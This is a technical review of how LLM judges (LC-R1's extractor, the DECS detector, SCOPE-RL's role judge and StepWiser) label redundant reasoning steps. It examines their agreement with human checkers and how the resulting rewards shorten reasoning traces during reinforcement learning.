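The two judges could give opposite labels to a mistake that the reasoner later corrects. Under the evaluation prompt, such a step is not an error. It can't be redundant or mechanical either, because those roles require a correct step. Read literally, the prompt would make it useful, because that role covers every remaining step. The description of the training roles is stricter and counts any locally invalid reasoning as an error, even if the final answer is right.

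### One trace, three sets of labels

Suppose the problem is to count the diagonals of a hexagon. The reference answer is 9, and the reasoner writes seven sentences. The labels below follow from the definitions, treating each sentence as one step for the SCOPE-RL judge.

| Sentence | LC-R1 extractor | DECS detector | SCOPE-RL judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Each of the 6 corners connects to 3 corners that are not its neighbors. | Copy | Chunk 1: no | Useful |
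| 2. 6 × 3 = 18. | Copy | Chunk 1: no | Mechanical |
| 3. But this counts every diagonal twice, so there are 9. | Copy | Chunk 2: yes | Useful |
| 4. The same method gives 24 for an octagon. | Leave out | Chunk 2: yes | Error |
| 5. Wait, maybe each corner connects to 4 others. | Leave out | Chunk 3: yes | Reversion |
| 6. No, leaving out the corner itself and its 2 neighbors leaves 3. | Leave out | Chunk 3: yes | Redundant |
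| 7. So the answer is 9. | Leave out | Chunk 3: yes | Redundant |

The extractor keeps the first three sentences. DECS keeps four, because no marker word separates the remark about the octagon from the answer. The remark is wrong, since an octagon has 20 diagonals, but neither method checks whether it is correct. The third chunk also gets a yes because it ends with the correct answer, but only the first yes counts.

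The SCOPE-RL judge labels two of the seven steps as useful. It distinguishes among the four sentences after the answer, which the extractor treats alike. It also ranks the multiplication in sentence 2 below the sentences around it, although the solution needs the result, so a mechanical step is not necessarily wasted. If the judge had treated sentences 5 and 6 as one step, the useful share would have risen from 29% to 33% with no change in the trace.

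### Labels from success rates

These judges all learn or apply labels that come from reading the trace. Xiong and colleagues trained a judge called StepWiser on labels that come from running the reasoner. After each step of a solution, the reasoner completes the rest 16 times, and the answer checker counts how many completions are correct. Let Q_i be the share that succeed after step i. They tried three rules for turning these shares into labels:

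- The absolute rule marks step i as good if Q_i > 0, which means that at least one completion succeeded.
- The ratio rule marks it as good if Q_i / Q_(i−1) is above a threshold, which they set at 0.8 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.7 for the 7-billion-parameter one.
- The third rule adds to Q_i a multiple of the change in the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds. The step is good if the total is above zero.

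Suppose 12 of the 16 completions succeed before a step. If the step contains a serious mistake, perhaps only 3 succeed afterwards. The ratio is 0.25, so the ratio rule marks the step as bad, while the absolute rule still marks it as good. If the step just repeats earlier work, about 12 completions should succeed again. The ratio is about 1, and all three rules mark the step as good.

StepWiser learns to predict these labels through reinforcement learning. It receives the problem, the earlier steps and the new step, but no reference answer. It writes an analysis and then a verdict, and earns a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label. It is prompted to judge whether the new step contains "any explicit errors". A correct but pointless step should therefore pass, because its label is good and it contains no error. A needless doubt can get a bad label only if it misleads the reasoner and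 lowers the success rate.

A higher threshold for the ratio would not fully solve this. Xiong and colleagues tested 1.0 and 1.2 before choosing the lower values. A threshold of 1 is meant to reject steps that leave the success rate unchanged, but with 16 completions, an estimate of a 75% success rate is typically off by about 11 percentage points, so many pointless steps would appear to help by chance. Necessary steps can also leave the rate unchanged. A capable reasoner would probably count the diagonals of a hexagon correctly in all 16 completions from the beginning, so none of the seven sentences could raise its success rate.

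The completions show whether the solution is still on course, because the reasoner can think for any length of time before answering. The truncation test of Zhai and colleagues makes the reasoner answer at once, so it shows whether the reasoner could have stopped. The judge that labels by reading is therefore the better of the two kinds for finding waste, as long as it is prompted to check whether steps are needed or repetitive. StepWiser is suited to finding errors, and its labels have the advantage of being based on what the reasoner did next.

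Xiong and colleagues also used StepWiser to reject bad steps as the reasoner wrote them, allowing up to five attempts at each step. With the ratio rule, this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 73.3% to 79.0%, but the average length of the accepted text rose from 610 to 653 tokens. For the smaller model, accuracy rose from 44.7% to 51.9% and length fell slightly, from 616 to 596 tokens. Neither model's solutions became much shorter, but they were already brief, so there was little waste to remove.

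Labels from success rates also take a lot of computation. Annotating the solutions of the 7-billion-parameter model took about 14 days on eight A100 graphics processors, and training the judge took another five. Xiong and colleagues lacked the computing resources to try the method on models that reason at length. A trace with 150 steps would need 2,400 completions, many of them thousands of tokens long.

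## How far can the judge's labels be trusted?

For each of the three judges described above, the developers compared the judge's labels with human judgment. Published agreement ranges from 88% to more than 99%, but the studies counted different things.

| | LC-R1 extractor | DECS detector | SCOPE-RL evaluation judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people checked | The part copied from a whole trace | The yes or no for each chunk | Whether each step is useful |
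| Sample | 100 test samples | Chunks from 100 correct responses per benchmark | About 1,250 steps from 50 traces |
| Checkers | Number not stated | Three annotators | Two experts |
| Did they see the judge's label? | Not stated | Yes | No |
| Agreement | 98% | 99% on science, 97% to 98% on code | 88% |

### Agreement with human checkers

In *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, human checkers found the extractor correct on 98 of 100 samples. With so few samples, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 93% to above 99%. The paper does not report whether the two failures cut the trace too early or too late, and an early cut does much more damage. The paper's valid thinking rates for models such as Qwen3-32B also come from this extractor, so they share its errors.

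Jiang and colleagues report that the DECS detector classified more than 99% of chunks correctly on a development set. The correct labels presumably came from Qwen2.5-72B, the larger model that labeled the training data. If so, the figure measures how often the detector's labels match the larger model's. The researchers also checked 100 of the larger model's labels and found no clear mistakes. But a model that is wrong 3% of the time would still show no mistakes in a sample of 100 about one time in 20.

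They then tested the detector outside mathematics, on a small reasoner's answers to science questions from GPQA and programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Three expert annotators independently accepted between 98.96% and 99.23% of the verdicts on science, and between 97.49% and 97.88% on code. Code may be harder because the final answer is a whole program. The annotators checked the detector's verdicts rather than labeling the chunks themselves, which makes it easier to let a doubtful verdict pass.

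Liu and colleagues ran a more careful study, using a sample of 50 traces that Qwen3-8B had written for GPQA, MATH-500 and AIME problems. Two experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics and physics independently marked each step as useful or not useful. They used the same definitions as the judge and did not see its labels. The judge assigned its usual five roles, and the researchers merged the four other than "useful" into one category.

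| Comparison | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First expert and second expert | 90% | 0.79 |
| Judge and first expert | 87% | 0.73 |
| Judge and second expert | 88% | 0.75 |
| Judge and the experts' combined verdict | 88% | 0.75 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected from random labels in the same proportions. The published error rates imply that about 55% of the steps were useful, which makes p_e about 51%. An agreement of 88% then gives (0.88 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.75.

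The judge's 88% overall agreement with the experts includes the 10% of steps on which the experts disagreed with each other. With only two possible labels, the judge always matched one expert on those steps, so each counted as half right. To reach 88% overall, the judge must have agreed with the experts on about 92% of the remaining steps, which means it was wrong on roughly one in 12 of the steps where both experts agreed.

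The experts' disagreement with one another also helps explain why this figure is lower than the other two. Whether a step is useful is partly a matter of opinion, unlike whether a chunk contains the answer 9, which is close to a matter of fact.

### What the expert comparison leaves out

The experts checked Gemini 3 Flash, the evaluation judge, but not GPT-4.1-mini, whose labels train the reasoner. Using separate models for training and evaluation is sensible, because a reasoner that has only learned to score well with one judge may not score well with the other. But Liu and colleagues also present the agreement figures as support for the training reward, which would require comparing GPT-4.1-mini's labels with the experts'.

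The study also doesn't show how well either model recognizes redundant steps. A judge could agree perfectly with the experts on which steps are useful and still confuse redundant steps with mechanical ones. That distinction probably matters most for shortening a trace. The training reward treats the roles very differently and penalizes errors most. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only the boundary between useful steps and the rest.

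The experts also received traces that the judge had already cut into steps, so the agreement figures would not reflect mistakes such as merging two repetitions into one step or dropping a hesitation. Liu and colleagues cite another test as evidence that the cutting is reliable. They used the judge to label traces from five Qwen3.5 models of different sizes. The share of steps labeled as errors fell from 16.5% for the smallest model to 0.3% for the largest. The share labeled useful rose from 50% for the smallest model to 64% for the third smallest, then stayed level while accuracy rose from 64% to 84%. The labels evidently distinguish a very weak model from a strong one. However, the test is weak evidence that the cutting is reliable, because a judge that merged repetitions in every model's traces could produce the same pattern.

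Finally, the 50 traces were a random sample, apparently including some with wrong answers. The training judge labels only traces with correct answers, where mistakes are probably rarer and harder to spot. The 50 traces also came from the reasoner before training, and its writing changes as it learns from the labels.

### How small errors add up

In DECS, the first yes ends the necessary prefix, so a single false yes anywhere before the answer puts the boundary too early. If the detector wrongly says yes to a fraction f of chunks, its errors are independent, and n chunks come before the one with the answer, the chance of an early boundary is

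1 − (1 − f)^n

If a detector mislabels 1% of chunks, the chance of at least one error in a 40-chunk trace is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. The detector could therefore put the boundary too early in about a third of such traces.

| False yes rate per chunk | 10 chunks before the answer | 40 chunks | 100 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 33% | 63% |
| 2.5% | 22% | 64% | 92% |

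The last row corresponds to the lowest human rating on code, assuming all the errors there were false alarms. But Jiang and colleagues report only the overall share of correct verdicts, so most of the errors could be misses, where the detector fails to flag a chunk that contains the answer. Judging how reliable the boundary is requires the false alarm rate, which can't be calculated from overall accuracy.

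The same arithmetic changes how the two small judges compare. The LC-R1 extractor's 98% applies to whole traces, so it already includes every chance to stop too early. The DECS detector could match that on traces with 40 chunks before the answer only if it gave a false yes to no more than about one chunk in 2,000.

A false alarm does more harm than a miss, partly because it has more chances to occur. Any chunk before the answer can trigger one, while a miss moves the boundary only if it falls on the first chunk that states the answer. A 1% miss rate therefore delays the boundary in just 1% of traces, however long they are. A false alarm also tends to move the boundary further. In the example with 40 chunks, the first false yes comes at chunk 19 on average, which puts about half of the necessary reasoning on the wrong side of the boundary. A miss moves the boundary to the next chunk that states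 the answer, which is often close by because reasoning models tend to check and repeat their results.

Misses and false alarms also affect training differently. A miss leaves some redundant text labeled as necessary, so the reasoner stays a little wordier than it has to be, whereas a false alarm labels necessary steps as redundant, and the reasoner may learn to leave them out and lose accuracy.

Given this imbalance, waiting for two yeses in a row could make sense. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 1%, the chance of two consecutive false alarms among 40 chunks is about 0.4%. However, this rule would place the boundary later in many traces, particularly when the reasoner states its answer once and then digresses before returning to it.

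LC-R1, described in *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, has a different safeguard. If the part that the extractor copied from a correct rollout does not contain the reference answer, the method penalizes the marker that ends the thinking. This catches cuts made before the answer first appears. It may miss a cut at a number that happens to equal the answer, such as the 5 in "a pentagon has 5 corners" when the answer is also 5.

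Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A problem whose answer is 5 gives the judge many more chances for a false alarm than one whose answer is 7,481. If errors cluster in certain problems, a given error rate will affect fewer traces than the table suggests, but the errors within those problems will be more consistent. DECS samples 16 rollouts per problem, and the judge could place the boundary too early in many of them for the same reason, so comparing them with one another would not cancel the mistake.

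Role labels behave differently because SCOPE-RL uses the share of steps in each role, so no single label decides the result. In the expert comparison, the judge accepted 15% of the steps that the experts considered not useful and rejected 10% of those they considered useful. If a fraction u of the steps in a trace is useful, the judge will on average report

0.9u + 0.15(1 − u) = 0.15 + 0.75u

The judge would give a trace with 80% useful steps a score of 75%, and one with 40% a score of 45%. It therefore shrinks real differences between traces by a quarter, and random errors in individual traces add noise.

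Suppose two rollouts have 25 steps each, with 15 useful steps in one and 12 in the other. If the judge makes independent errors at these rates, it would rank the rollouts in the wrong order about 12% of the time and give them equal shares of useful steps another 11%. This noise should largely average out over thousands of comparisons, unlike errors the judge makes consistently on a certain kind of step. The calculation also assumes that GPT-4.1-mini is as accurate as Gemini 3 Flash, which nobody has shown.

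### Small models as judges

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, the models behind the two small judges, without fine-tuning, along with 14 other models of up to 14 billion parameters. Each model judged only whether the final answer to a problem was correct, given the problem, the reference answer and a full solution by one of two other models. A program compared the answers to determine which verdicts were right. Each model gave 64,824 verdicts per setting on eight benchmarks.

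The table shows results for three judges that had to answer in at most 10 tokens. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and the task in HellaSwag is to choose the most sensible continuation of a text.

| Judge | MATH | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | All eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 84% | 72% | 67% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 91% | 69% | 56% | 78% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 92% | 88% | 80% | 90% |

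Phi-4 was the most accurate of the 16 small judges, but it disagreed with the program on one verdict in ten despite being given the reference answer. Some of the figures are also less impressive than they look. On GSM8K, the two models that wrote the solutions solved 95% and 82% of the problems, so a judge that always said "correct" would have been right about 89% of the time, compared with 74% for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

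The DECS detector does a different task, but its much higher scores suggest that fine-tuning helped a lot. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from above 90% in mathematics to below 62% on all three general reasoning benchmarks, so a judge that is accurate in one subject may not be accurate in others. The DECS detector remained accurate on science and code, but it was tested on only one benchmark of each.

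Letting a judge reason at length before its verdict did not reliably help. Laddha and colleagues also let the judges write up to 8,192 tokens before the verdict. In mathematics, 8 of the 13 judges they tested both ways did better with the short verdict. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 91% to 80% on MATH when it reasoned first. On general reasoning, 8 of the 13 did better when they reasoned first, and Qwen3-4B gained 23 percentage points on a benchmark about what pronouns refer to.

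The researchers suggest that checking a mathematical answer mostly involves matching numbers or symbols, so deliberation adds little. The DECS detector's short verdicts fit this explanation. It is less clear that a quick verdict would work for labeling a step's role, which depends on the rest of the trace.

The wording of the instructions can also affect a judge's accuracy. When Laddha and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to be lenient, its accuracy dropped from 87% to 77%. Telling Phi-4-mini to be strict lowered its accuracy from 88% to 76% when it reasoned at length. Qwen3-14B's short verdicts hardly changed under any of the six personas they tried. A judge like SCOPE-RL's, which gets the definitions of its roles only from the prompt, could be similarly sensitive if the underlying model is weak.

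Judges do considerably worse when they rate quality. In another part of the study, the models scored 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.52 with human ratings, where 1 means both sets of scores put the summaries in the same order and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.32 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.15 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

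Skill at checking answers was also a poor predictor of skill at rating conversations. Phi-4 ranked first at checking answers but ninth at rating conversations, where its ratings were compared with those of two much larger models. None of these ratings concerned conciseness, but scoring a whole trace for conciseness would be a similar task. Checking whether a particular chunk contains a particular answer is much closer to what small models do well.

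### Judging without a reference answer

None of the four studies measures how much accuracy the judges would lose without the reference answer. Laddha and colleagues call judging without one a distinct and harder task and leave it for future work.

Not having a reference answer might matter little for finding the first correct answer. DECS labels only rollouts that have passed the answer checker, so the answer at the end of the trace is already known to be right, and the detector could look for that answer instead. But the answer checker needs a reference too. On a problem without one, a judge can at best find where the reasoner first states its own final answer, which may be wrong. Training on that boundary would teach the reasoner to stop at its first answer whether or not it was right.

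A trace published by Liu and colleagues illustrates another way that role labels depend on the reference. The task is to find the degree of the polynomial formed by adding three fractions that contain x. The answer is 0 because the sum is always 1. The reasoner first concludes that the degree is 2, then tries some numbers, gets a sum of 1, and begins to doubt its conclusion.

A judge given the reference answer, 0, can recognize that the doubt is justified. Without the reference, it would have to work out the polynomial itself. If it made the same mistake as the reasoner, it would label the reversion as needless and what follows as an error, penalizing the steps that corrected the solution.

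Even with the reference answer, the judge has to do much of the checking itself, because a final answer of 0 doesn't show which intermediate steps are valid.

Xiong and colleagues trained a judge, StepWiser, to predict success rates. It needs reference answers only during its own training, when the answer checker uses them to produce the judge's training labels. A judge trained this way could label steps in new problems without known answers, as long as they resemble its training problems.

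### Agreement between judges from different families

One way to check a judge without human experts is to compare it with a judge from another company, but this works only if the two make different mistakes. Laddha and colleagues tested this indirectly. They took their five best judges, from the Phi-4 and Qwen3 families, and had all ten possible panels of three decide by majority vote.

The best panel, made up of two Phi-4 models and one Qwen3 model, was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for Phi-4 alone. If the three judges had made their errors independently, the panel would have reached about 97%. Panels whose judges criticized one another's verdicts before voting were 0.7 to 3.3 points less accurate than their strongest member alone.

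The researchers conclude that the top judges share most of their mistakes. Some of these may instead be mistakes by the program that checks the verdicts, which the researchers acknowledge may misread a small fraction of answers. On ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, Phi-4, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B all scored between 87.8% and 88.0% with short verdicts, which is suspiciously close for models of different sizes and origins. Either way, a second judge that agrees with the first adds less assurance than it seems to.

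The evidence for role labels is thinner. Liu and colleagues use judges from two companies but do not report how often the two judges give a step the same label. In each of their four training runs, the stage that rewarded the reasoner according to GPT-4.1-mini's labels also raised the share of steps that Gemini 3 Flash judged useful, by 3.3 to 4.8 percentage points. The two models' criteria for usefulness must therefore overlap to some extent. However, the models could still disagree often about individual steps, and they could share a preference that human experts would not endorse.

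## How does marking the first correct answer teach a model to stop?

The LC-R1 extractor and the DECS detector both mark where the correct answer first appears in a trace. Training then has to make the reasoner more likely to stop there, without discouraging the steps that led to the answer. LC-R1 deletes the text after the mark and trains on the rest, while DECS keeps the whole trace and gives the text after the mark a lower reward.

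### LC-R1: training on the shortened trace

Suppose a rollout reaches the answer in 800 tokens, checks it for another 800, and then writes an end-of-thinking marker and a final answer. LC-R1 (June 2025) removes the checking, so the marker and final answer directly follow the first 800 tokens. The training update then adjusts the probability of each token in this edited text.

The reasoner never wrote the marker at that point, but if the marker has a positive advantage there, the reasoner becomes more likely to write it next time. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so a continuation such as "Wait" becomes less likely, even though the deleted text isn't used in the update.

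*Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models* defines two rewards for this update. The length reward compares the edited rollouts in a group. If L'_i is the length of rollout i after the cut, a correct rollout earns

length reward = 1 − L'_i / (largest L' among the group's correct rollouts)

and a wrong one earns 0. LC-R1 adds this to one point for a correct answer and one for the proper format, then subtracts the group's mean. It does not divide by the standard deviation. The result is the advantage of every token in the edited rollout.

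The compress reward applies only to the marker that ends the thinking. If the trace had T_i thinking tokens before the cut and T'_i after it, the marker earns an extra

- 1 − T'_i / T_i if the rollout is correct and the shortened thinking contains the reference answer
- −1 if the rollout is correct but the shortened thinking does not contain the reference answer
- 0 if the rollout is wrong

The −1 penalty also applies to rollouts in which the reasoner finishes thinking without stating the answer, then gives the correct answer in its final response. This discourages the reasoner from skipping the reasoning altogether.

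The table applies these formulas to four correct rollouts, with both rewards at full weight, as in the experiments.

| Length after the cut | Share of thinking removed | Length reward | Advantage of ordinary tokens | Advantage of the end marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 50% | 0.75 | +0.375 | +0.875 |
| 2,000 tokens | 40% | 0.50 | +0.125 | +0.525 |
| 3,000 tokens | 50% | 0.25 | −0.125 | +0.375 |
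| 4,000 tokens | 20% | 0 | −0.375 | −0.175 |

In the first three rollouts, the update makes the reasoner more likely to stop at the first correct answer. In the fourth, it makes the reasoner less likely to stop there, because the compress reward of 0.2 is too small to offset the low length reward.

The length reward also counts only the steps that remain after the cut, so it discourages length in the steps that the judge labeled as necessary. Every step that led to the answer in the fourth rollout gets −0.375. This may teach the reasoner to find shorter solutions, but it may also teach it to skip steps it needs.

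### What each LC-R1 reward contributes

The researchers trained two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 2,500 problems from AIME competitions and the MATH dataset. They also trained versions without one of the two rewards. The changes below are relative to the original models and averaged over seven benchmarks. The last column gives the share of thinking up to the first correct answer. Before training, this share was 59% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 56% for the smaller one.

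| Model | Rewards | Change in length | Change in accuracy | Thinking up to the first correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Both | −46% | −1.8% | 97% |
| 7B | Compress only | −25% | −1.8% | 93% |
| 7B | Length only | −27% | +0.3% | 72% |
| 1.5B | Both | −52% | −2.1% | 99% |
| 1.5B | Compress only | −48% | −3.4% | 95% |
| 1.5B | Length only | −38% | −1.7% | 71% |

The larger model's 1.8% relative loss in accuracy amounts to 1.4 percentage points on average. Its accuracy fell most on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 91.6% to 88.1%, as the average output shrank from 1,842 tokens to 450. Accuracy rose slightly on science questions and programming, which were not in the training data.

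The compress reward removes nearly all the text after the answer, and the length reward shortens the output more generally. Together they cut more text than either alone. Surprisingly, for both models, training with only the compress reward reduced accuracy more than training with only the length reward, even though the compress reward targets text that is supposed to be unnecessary.

One possible reason is that the reasoner, unlike the extractor, has no reference answer. Once it has learned to stop at its first answer, it will also stop when that answer is wrong, skipping the checks that might have corrected it. But the differences in accuracy are small, and the researchers sampled only eight times per problem on most benchmarks.

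They also sampled 256 answers to each of the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME to measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. The trained and original models scored almost the same from k = 1 to k = 128. Training evidently did not reduce the range of problems the reasoner could solve with enough attempts, at least on this set.

### Do length penalties suppress exploration?

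Jiang and colleagues, who presented DECS at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, argue that length penalties such as LC-R1's discourage useful exploration and can reward the first redundant token after the answer.

The first criticism concerns high-entropy tokens, which occur where the reasoner spreads its probability over several plausible next tokens. Typical examples are "wait", "however" and "alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Jiang and colleagues draw on earlier research that attributes much of reasoning models' success to these tokens.

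Their argument starts with easy problems, meaning those where every rollout in the group is correct. They assume a penalty proportional to length and exploratory tokens spread evenly through the text, at about 20% of all tokens. The first section's example had four correct rollouts, which would then contain the following numbers of exploratory tokens:

| Length of rollout | Exploratory tokens | Advantage | Tokens × advantage |
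|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 200 | +1.07 | +214 |
| 2,000 tokens | 400 | +0.53 | +214 |
| 3,000 tokens | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| 6,000 tokens | 1,200 | −1.60 | −1,924 |

The four advantages add up to zero, but the longest rollout has the most tokens, so the total over all exploratory tokens is about −1,497. In general, for a group of G rollouts whose lengths have standard deviation σ_L, the total is −0.2 × G × σ_L. The more the lengths vary, the stronger the push against exploratory tokens.

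Harder problems push the other way. If some rollouts are wrong, the correct ones usually get positive advantages, and so do their exploratory tokens. Theorem 1 combines the two effects. If κ is the share of easy problems in a training batch, exploratory tokens in correct rollouts can become more likely on average only if

κ × σ_L < C

where C depends on the rollouts in the batch. Jiang and colleagues do not estimate C, so the theorem indicates which batches are riskier but not how many easy problems are too many.

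The result depends on how the update averages tokens. Jiang and colleagues weight every token in the group equally, so longer rollouts have more influence on the update. The original version of GRPO averages within each rollout first, which would make the four contributions in the table cancel out.

The proof also has a gap. It replaces each token's probability with 1 to get an upper limit on the total, which is invalid for rollouts with negative advantages. The conclusion still holds if exploratory tokens are about as probable in long rollouts as in short ones, but it can fail if they are much less probable in long rollouts.

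The calculation also doesn't use anything specific to exploratory tokens, so it would apply equally to commas if they were spread evenly. Exploratory tokens may still be affected more in practice, because a small push can change the outcome when the reasoner has several plausible continuations but hardly matters when it has only one.

Other researchers have found problems consistent with this criticism. *DRPO* (2026) also attributes lost accuracy to the negative advantages that GRPO can assign to long but correct rollouts. To fix this, it compares correct rollouts only with one another. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) tracked training with two length penalty designs. Shorter rollouts in a group were more often correct at first, but this link weakened during training. A stronger penalty shortened the output faster but lost more accuracy for the same reduction in length.

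These results do not show that exploratory tokens are the cause, and *DLER* offers another explanation. It studied the simplest penalty, which gives no reward to any output past a length limit, and found that this made advantages more variable and GRPO's estimates of them more biased. Normalizing rewards over the whole batch instead of within each group stabilized training and restored accuracy. On this account, the problem is how GRPO scales rewards, at least for that kind of penalty.

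Jiang and colleagues counted words that signal self-correction and words that introduce alternatives, before and after DECS training. The first kind became much rarer, while the second hardly changed. This suggests that DECS preserves exploration, but counting the same words for a model trained with an ordinary length penalty would test more directly whether such a penalty reduces exploration.

### Do they reward the first redundant token?

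For individual rollouts, the second criticism follows from giving every token the same advantage. If the 1,000-token rollout in the table continues past its answer, training reinforces its first redundant token, such as the "Wait" that begins an unnecessary check.

Theorem 2 makes the stronger claim that a length penalty encourages the first redundant token on average. It again assumes an easy problem and a penalty proportional to length. It also assumes that every rollout continues past its answer, and that the reasoner is at least as likely to write the opening of a shorter rollout as the opening of a longer one. The proof weights each rollout's advantage by the probability of its opening. Shorter rollouts have the positive advantages, so the weighted average is positive.

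The extra weights seem to count probability twice, because the reasoner already produces its more probable rollouts more often. Each rollout has one first redundant token, and without the weights, the advantages of these tokens average exactly zero. The more defensible conclusion is that a length penalty does not consistently discourage the first step past the answer. It mainly discourages later redundant tokens, which are more common in long rollouts.

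That weaker conclusion is enough to motivate DECS. A reasoning model writes one token at a time, so if it ends its thinking right after the answer, it never writes the redundant text that would have followed.

### The DECS reward at one position

DECS gives each token its own reward. In a correct rollout of length L_i, the reward is

- 1.1 for tokens in the necessary prefix and in the final response
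- 1.0 − 0.1 × L_i / L_max for thinking tokens after the necessary prefix

L_max is the maximum length. All tokens in a wrong rollout get 0.

The method then compares rewards position by position, so the 1,500th token of one rollout competes with the 1,500th token of the others. Suppose that four correct rollouts have reached this position. Three are still working toward the answer, and one has passed it and will end up at half the maximum length. The first three earn 1.1 and the fourth earns 0.95. The mean is 1.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.065, which gives the following advantages:

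| Rollout at token 1,500 | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Three rollouts still before the answer | 1.1 each | +0.58 each |
| One rollout past the answer | 0.95 | −1.73 |

The reasoner becomes less likely to write the redundant token and slightly more likely to write the necessary ones. As with a plain length penalty, the size of the reward gap doesn't matter here, so any reward below 1.1 for the fourth rollout would give the same advantages. Length affects the result only when at least two rollouts continue past their first correct answer.

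If none of the four rollouts had reached the answer yet, they would all earn 1.1 and get an advantage of zero. DECS therefore never penalizes a correct rollout for taking a long time to reach the answer. It may slightly favor slow solutions, because their necessary tokens get positive advantages once other rollouts are past the answer. LC-R1's length reward favors faster solutions instead.

A wrong rollout in the group can make training encourage the redundant token as well as the necessary ones. If one of the three rollouts before the answer is wrong, its reward is 0 and the mean falls to 0.79. The redundant token's reward of 0.95 is then above the mean, so its advantage becomes +0.35. The necessary tokens still get a larger advantage of +0.68.

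In a larger group, a redundant token can still be penalized when a few rollouts are wrong. If one of 16 rollouts continues past its answer and gets a reward of 0.95 there, the redundant token's advantage turns positive once three of the others are wrong. So DECS teaches the reasoner to stop mainly on problems it almost always solves.

### Is the first redundant token always penalized?

Jiang and colleagues argue that DECS always gives the first redundant token a negative advantage. The argument can apply only to groups where all or nearly all rollouts are correct, and it assumes that rollouts with longer necessary prefixes are also longer overall. When one rollout passes its first correct answer, any longer rollouts have not yet reached theirs, so they still earn 1.1. Shorter rollouts earn at least as much as the one that just passed its answer, so that rollout's reward is below average.

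The assumption can fail if a rollout reaches the answer late and then finishes quickly. In the following example, all four rollouts are correct, and at token 1,501 each has already reached the answer but has not finished its reasoning.

| Rollout | Answer first appears at token | Total length | Advantage at token 1,501 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,500 | 2,000 | +1.07 |
| B | 1,200 | 3,000 | +0.53 |
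| C | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| D | 800 | 7,000 | −1.60 |

No rollout earns 1.1 at this position, so the rollouts' rewards differ only because of total length, and the advantages are the same as under a plain length penalty. Token 1,501 is rollout A's first redundant token, and its advantage is positive, so training makes it more likely. The guarantee fails in exactly the situation Theorem 2 describes, where every rollout has continued past its answer.

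In practice, the first redundant token may rarely earn an above-average reward. Jiang and colleagues found no case of this in rollouts from four points in the training of their 1.5-billion-parameter model and five in that of their 7-billion-parameter model. Each group has 16 rollouts, and some have usually finished by the time the slowest one reaches its answer. The method assigns a reward of 1.1 to the empty positions after a finished rollout, which raises the average.

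How much protection this gives depends on the exact reward. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Zhou and Hu, 2026) builds its method on a reproduction of DECS. In that version, a redundant token earns 1.1 − 0.1 × L_i / L_max, which is 0.1 more than in the published formula. A short rollout's redundant tokens then earn barely less than necessary ones.

The table shows how easily the guarantee could fail under each version. The values are for the first redundant token of a 2,000-token rollout in a group of 16 correct rollouts, with a maximum length of 16,384 tokens. At that position, some of the other rollouts receive 1.1, and the rest have reached their answers but are still thinking. The last two columns show how much longer than 2,000 tokens the rollouts that are still thinking must be, on average, for the token to get a positive advantage.

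| Other rollouts earning 1.1 | Published formula | Version of Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any amount | Any amount |
| 1 | About 1,300 tokens | About 140 tokens |
| 4 | About 6,700 tokens | About 730 tokens |

A few finished rollouts make an exception unlikely under the published formula, but exceptions could be fairly common under the other version. If the original training code also used that version, the guarantee is weaker than the paper suggests.

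### Rationing the easy problems

Easy problems provide most of the signal to stop, but Theorem 1 identifies them as the main threat to exploration. DECS therefore limits their share of each training batch. It discards problems where all rollouts are wrong and samples extra problems to fill the batch. It sets the share of easy problems, κ, with the rule

κ_new = κ_old + β × (R_new − R_old)

Here R is the necessary prefix's average share of the thinking in correct rollouts, and β is the scheduling coefficient. The share of easy problems cannot fall below zero or exceed the proportion that the sampling produces.

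At the start of training, about half of the thinking is redundant, and penalizing it would affect many exploratory tokens, so the batches contain few easy problems. As the traces become less redundant and R rises, the rule adds more of them. R starts at about 0.5 and cannot exceed 1, so with the chosen coefficient of 0.2, easy problems can make up at most about 10% of a batch.

Jiang and colleagues tested five coefficients on the 2024 AIME. At 0, the batches contained no easy problems at all.

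| Coefficient | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.0% | 12,202 | 50.7% | 10,508 |
| 0 | 33.0% | 7,960 | 57.3% | 8,277 |
| 0.1 | 31.8% | 6,876 | 54.2% | 7,525 |
| 0.2 | 31.3% | 5,550 | 51.3% | 5,277 |
| 0.3 | 29.2% | 5,497 | 50.0% | 5,114 |
| 0.5 | 25.4% | 5,019 | 44.0% | 4,905 |

Both models became less accurate and wrote shorter traces with each increase in the coefficient. As it rose from 0 to 0.5, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy dropped from 57.3% to 44.0%, well below where it started. The trade-off was especially poor between 0.2 and 0.5, where that model's traces shortened by only 372 tokens while its accuracy fell by 7.4 percentage points.

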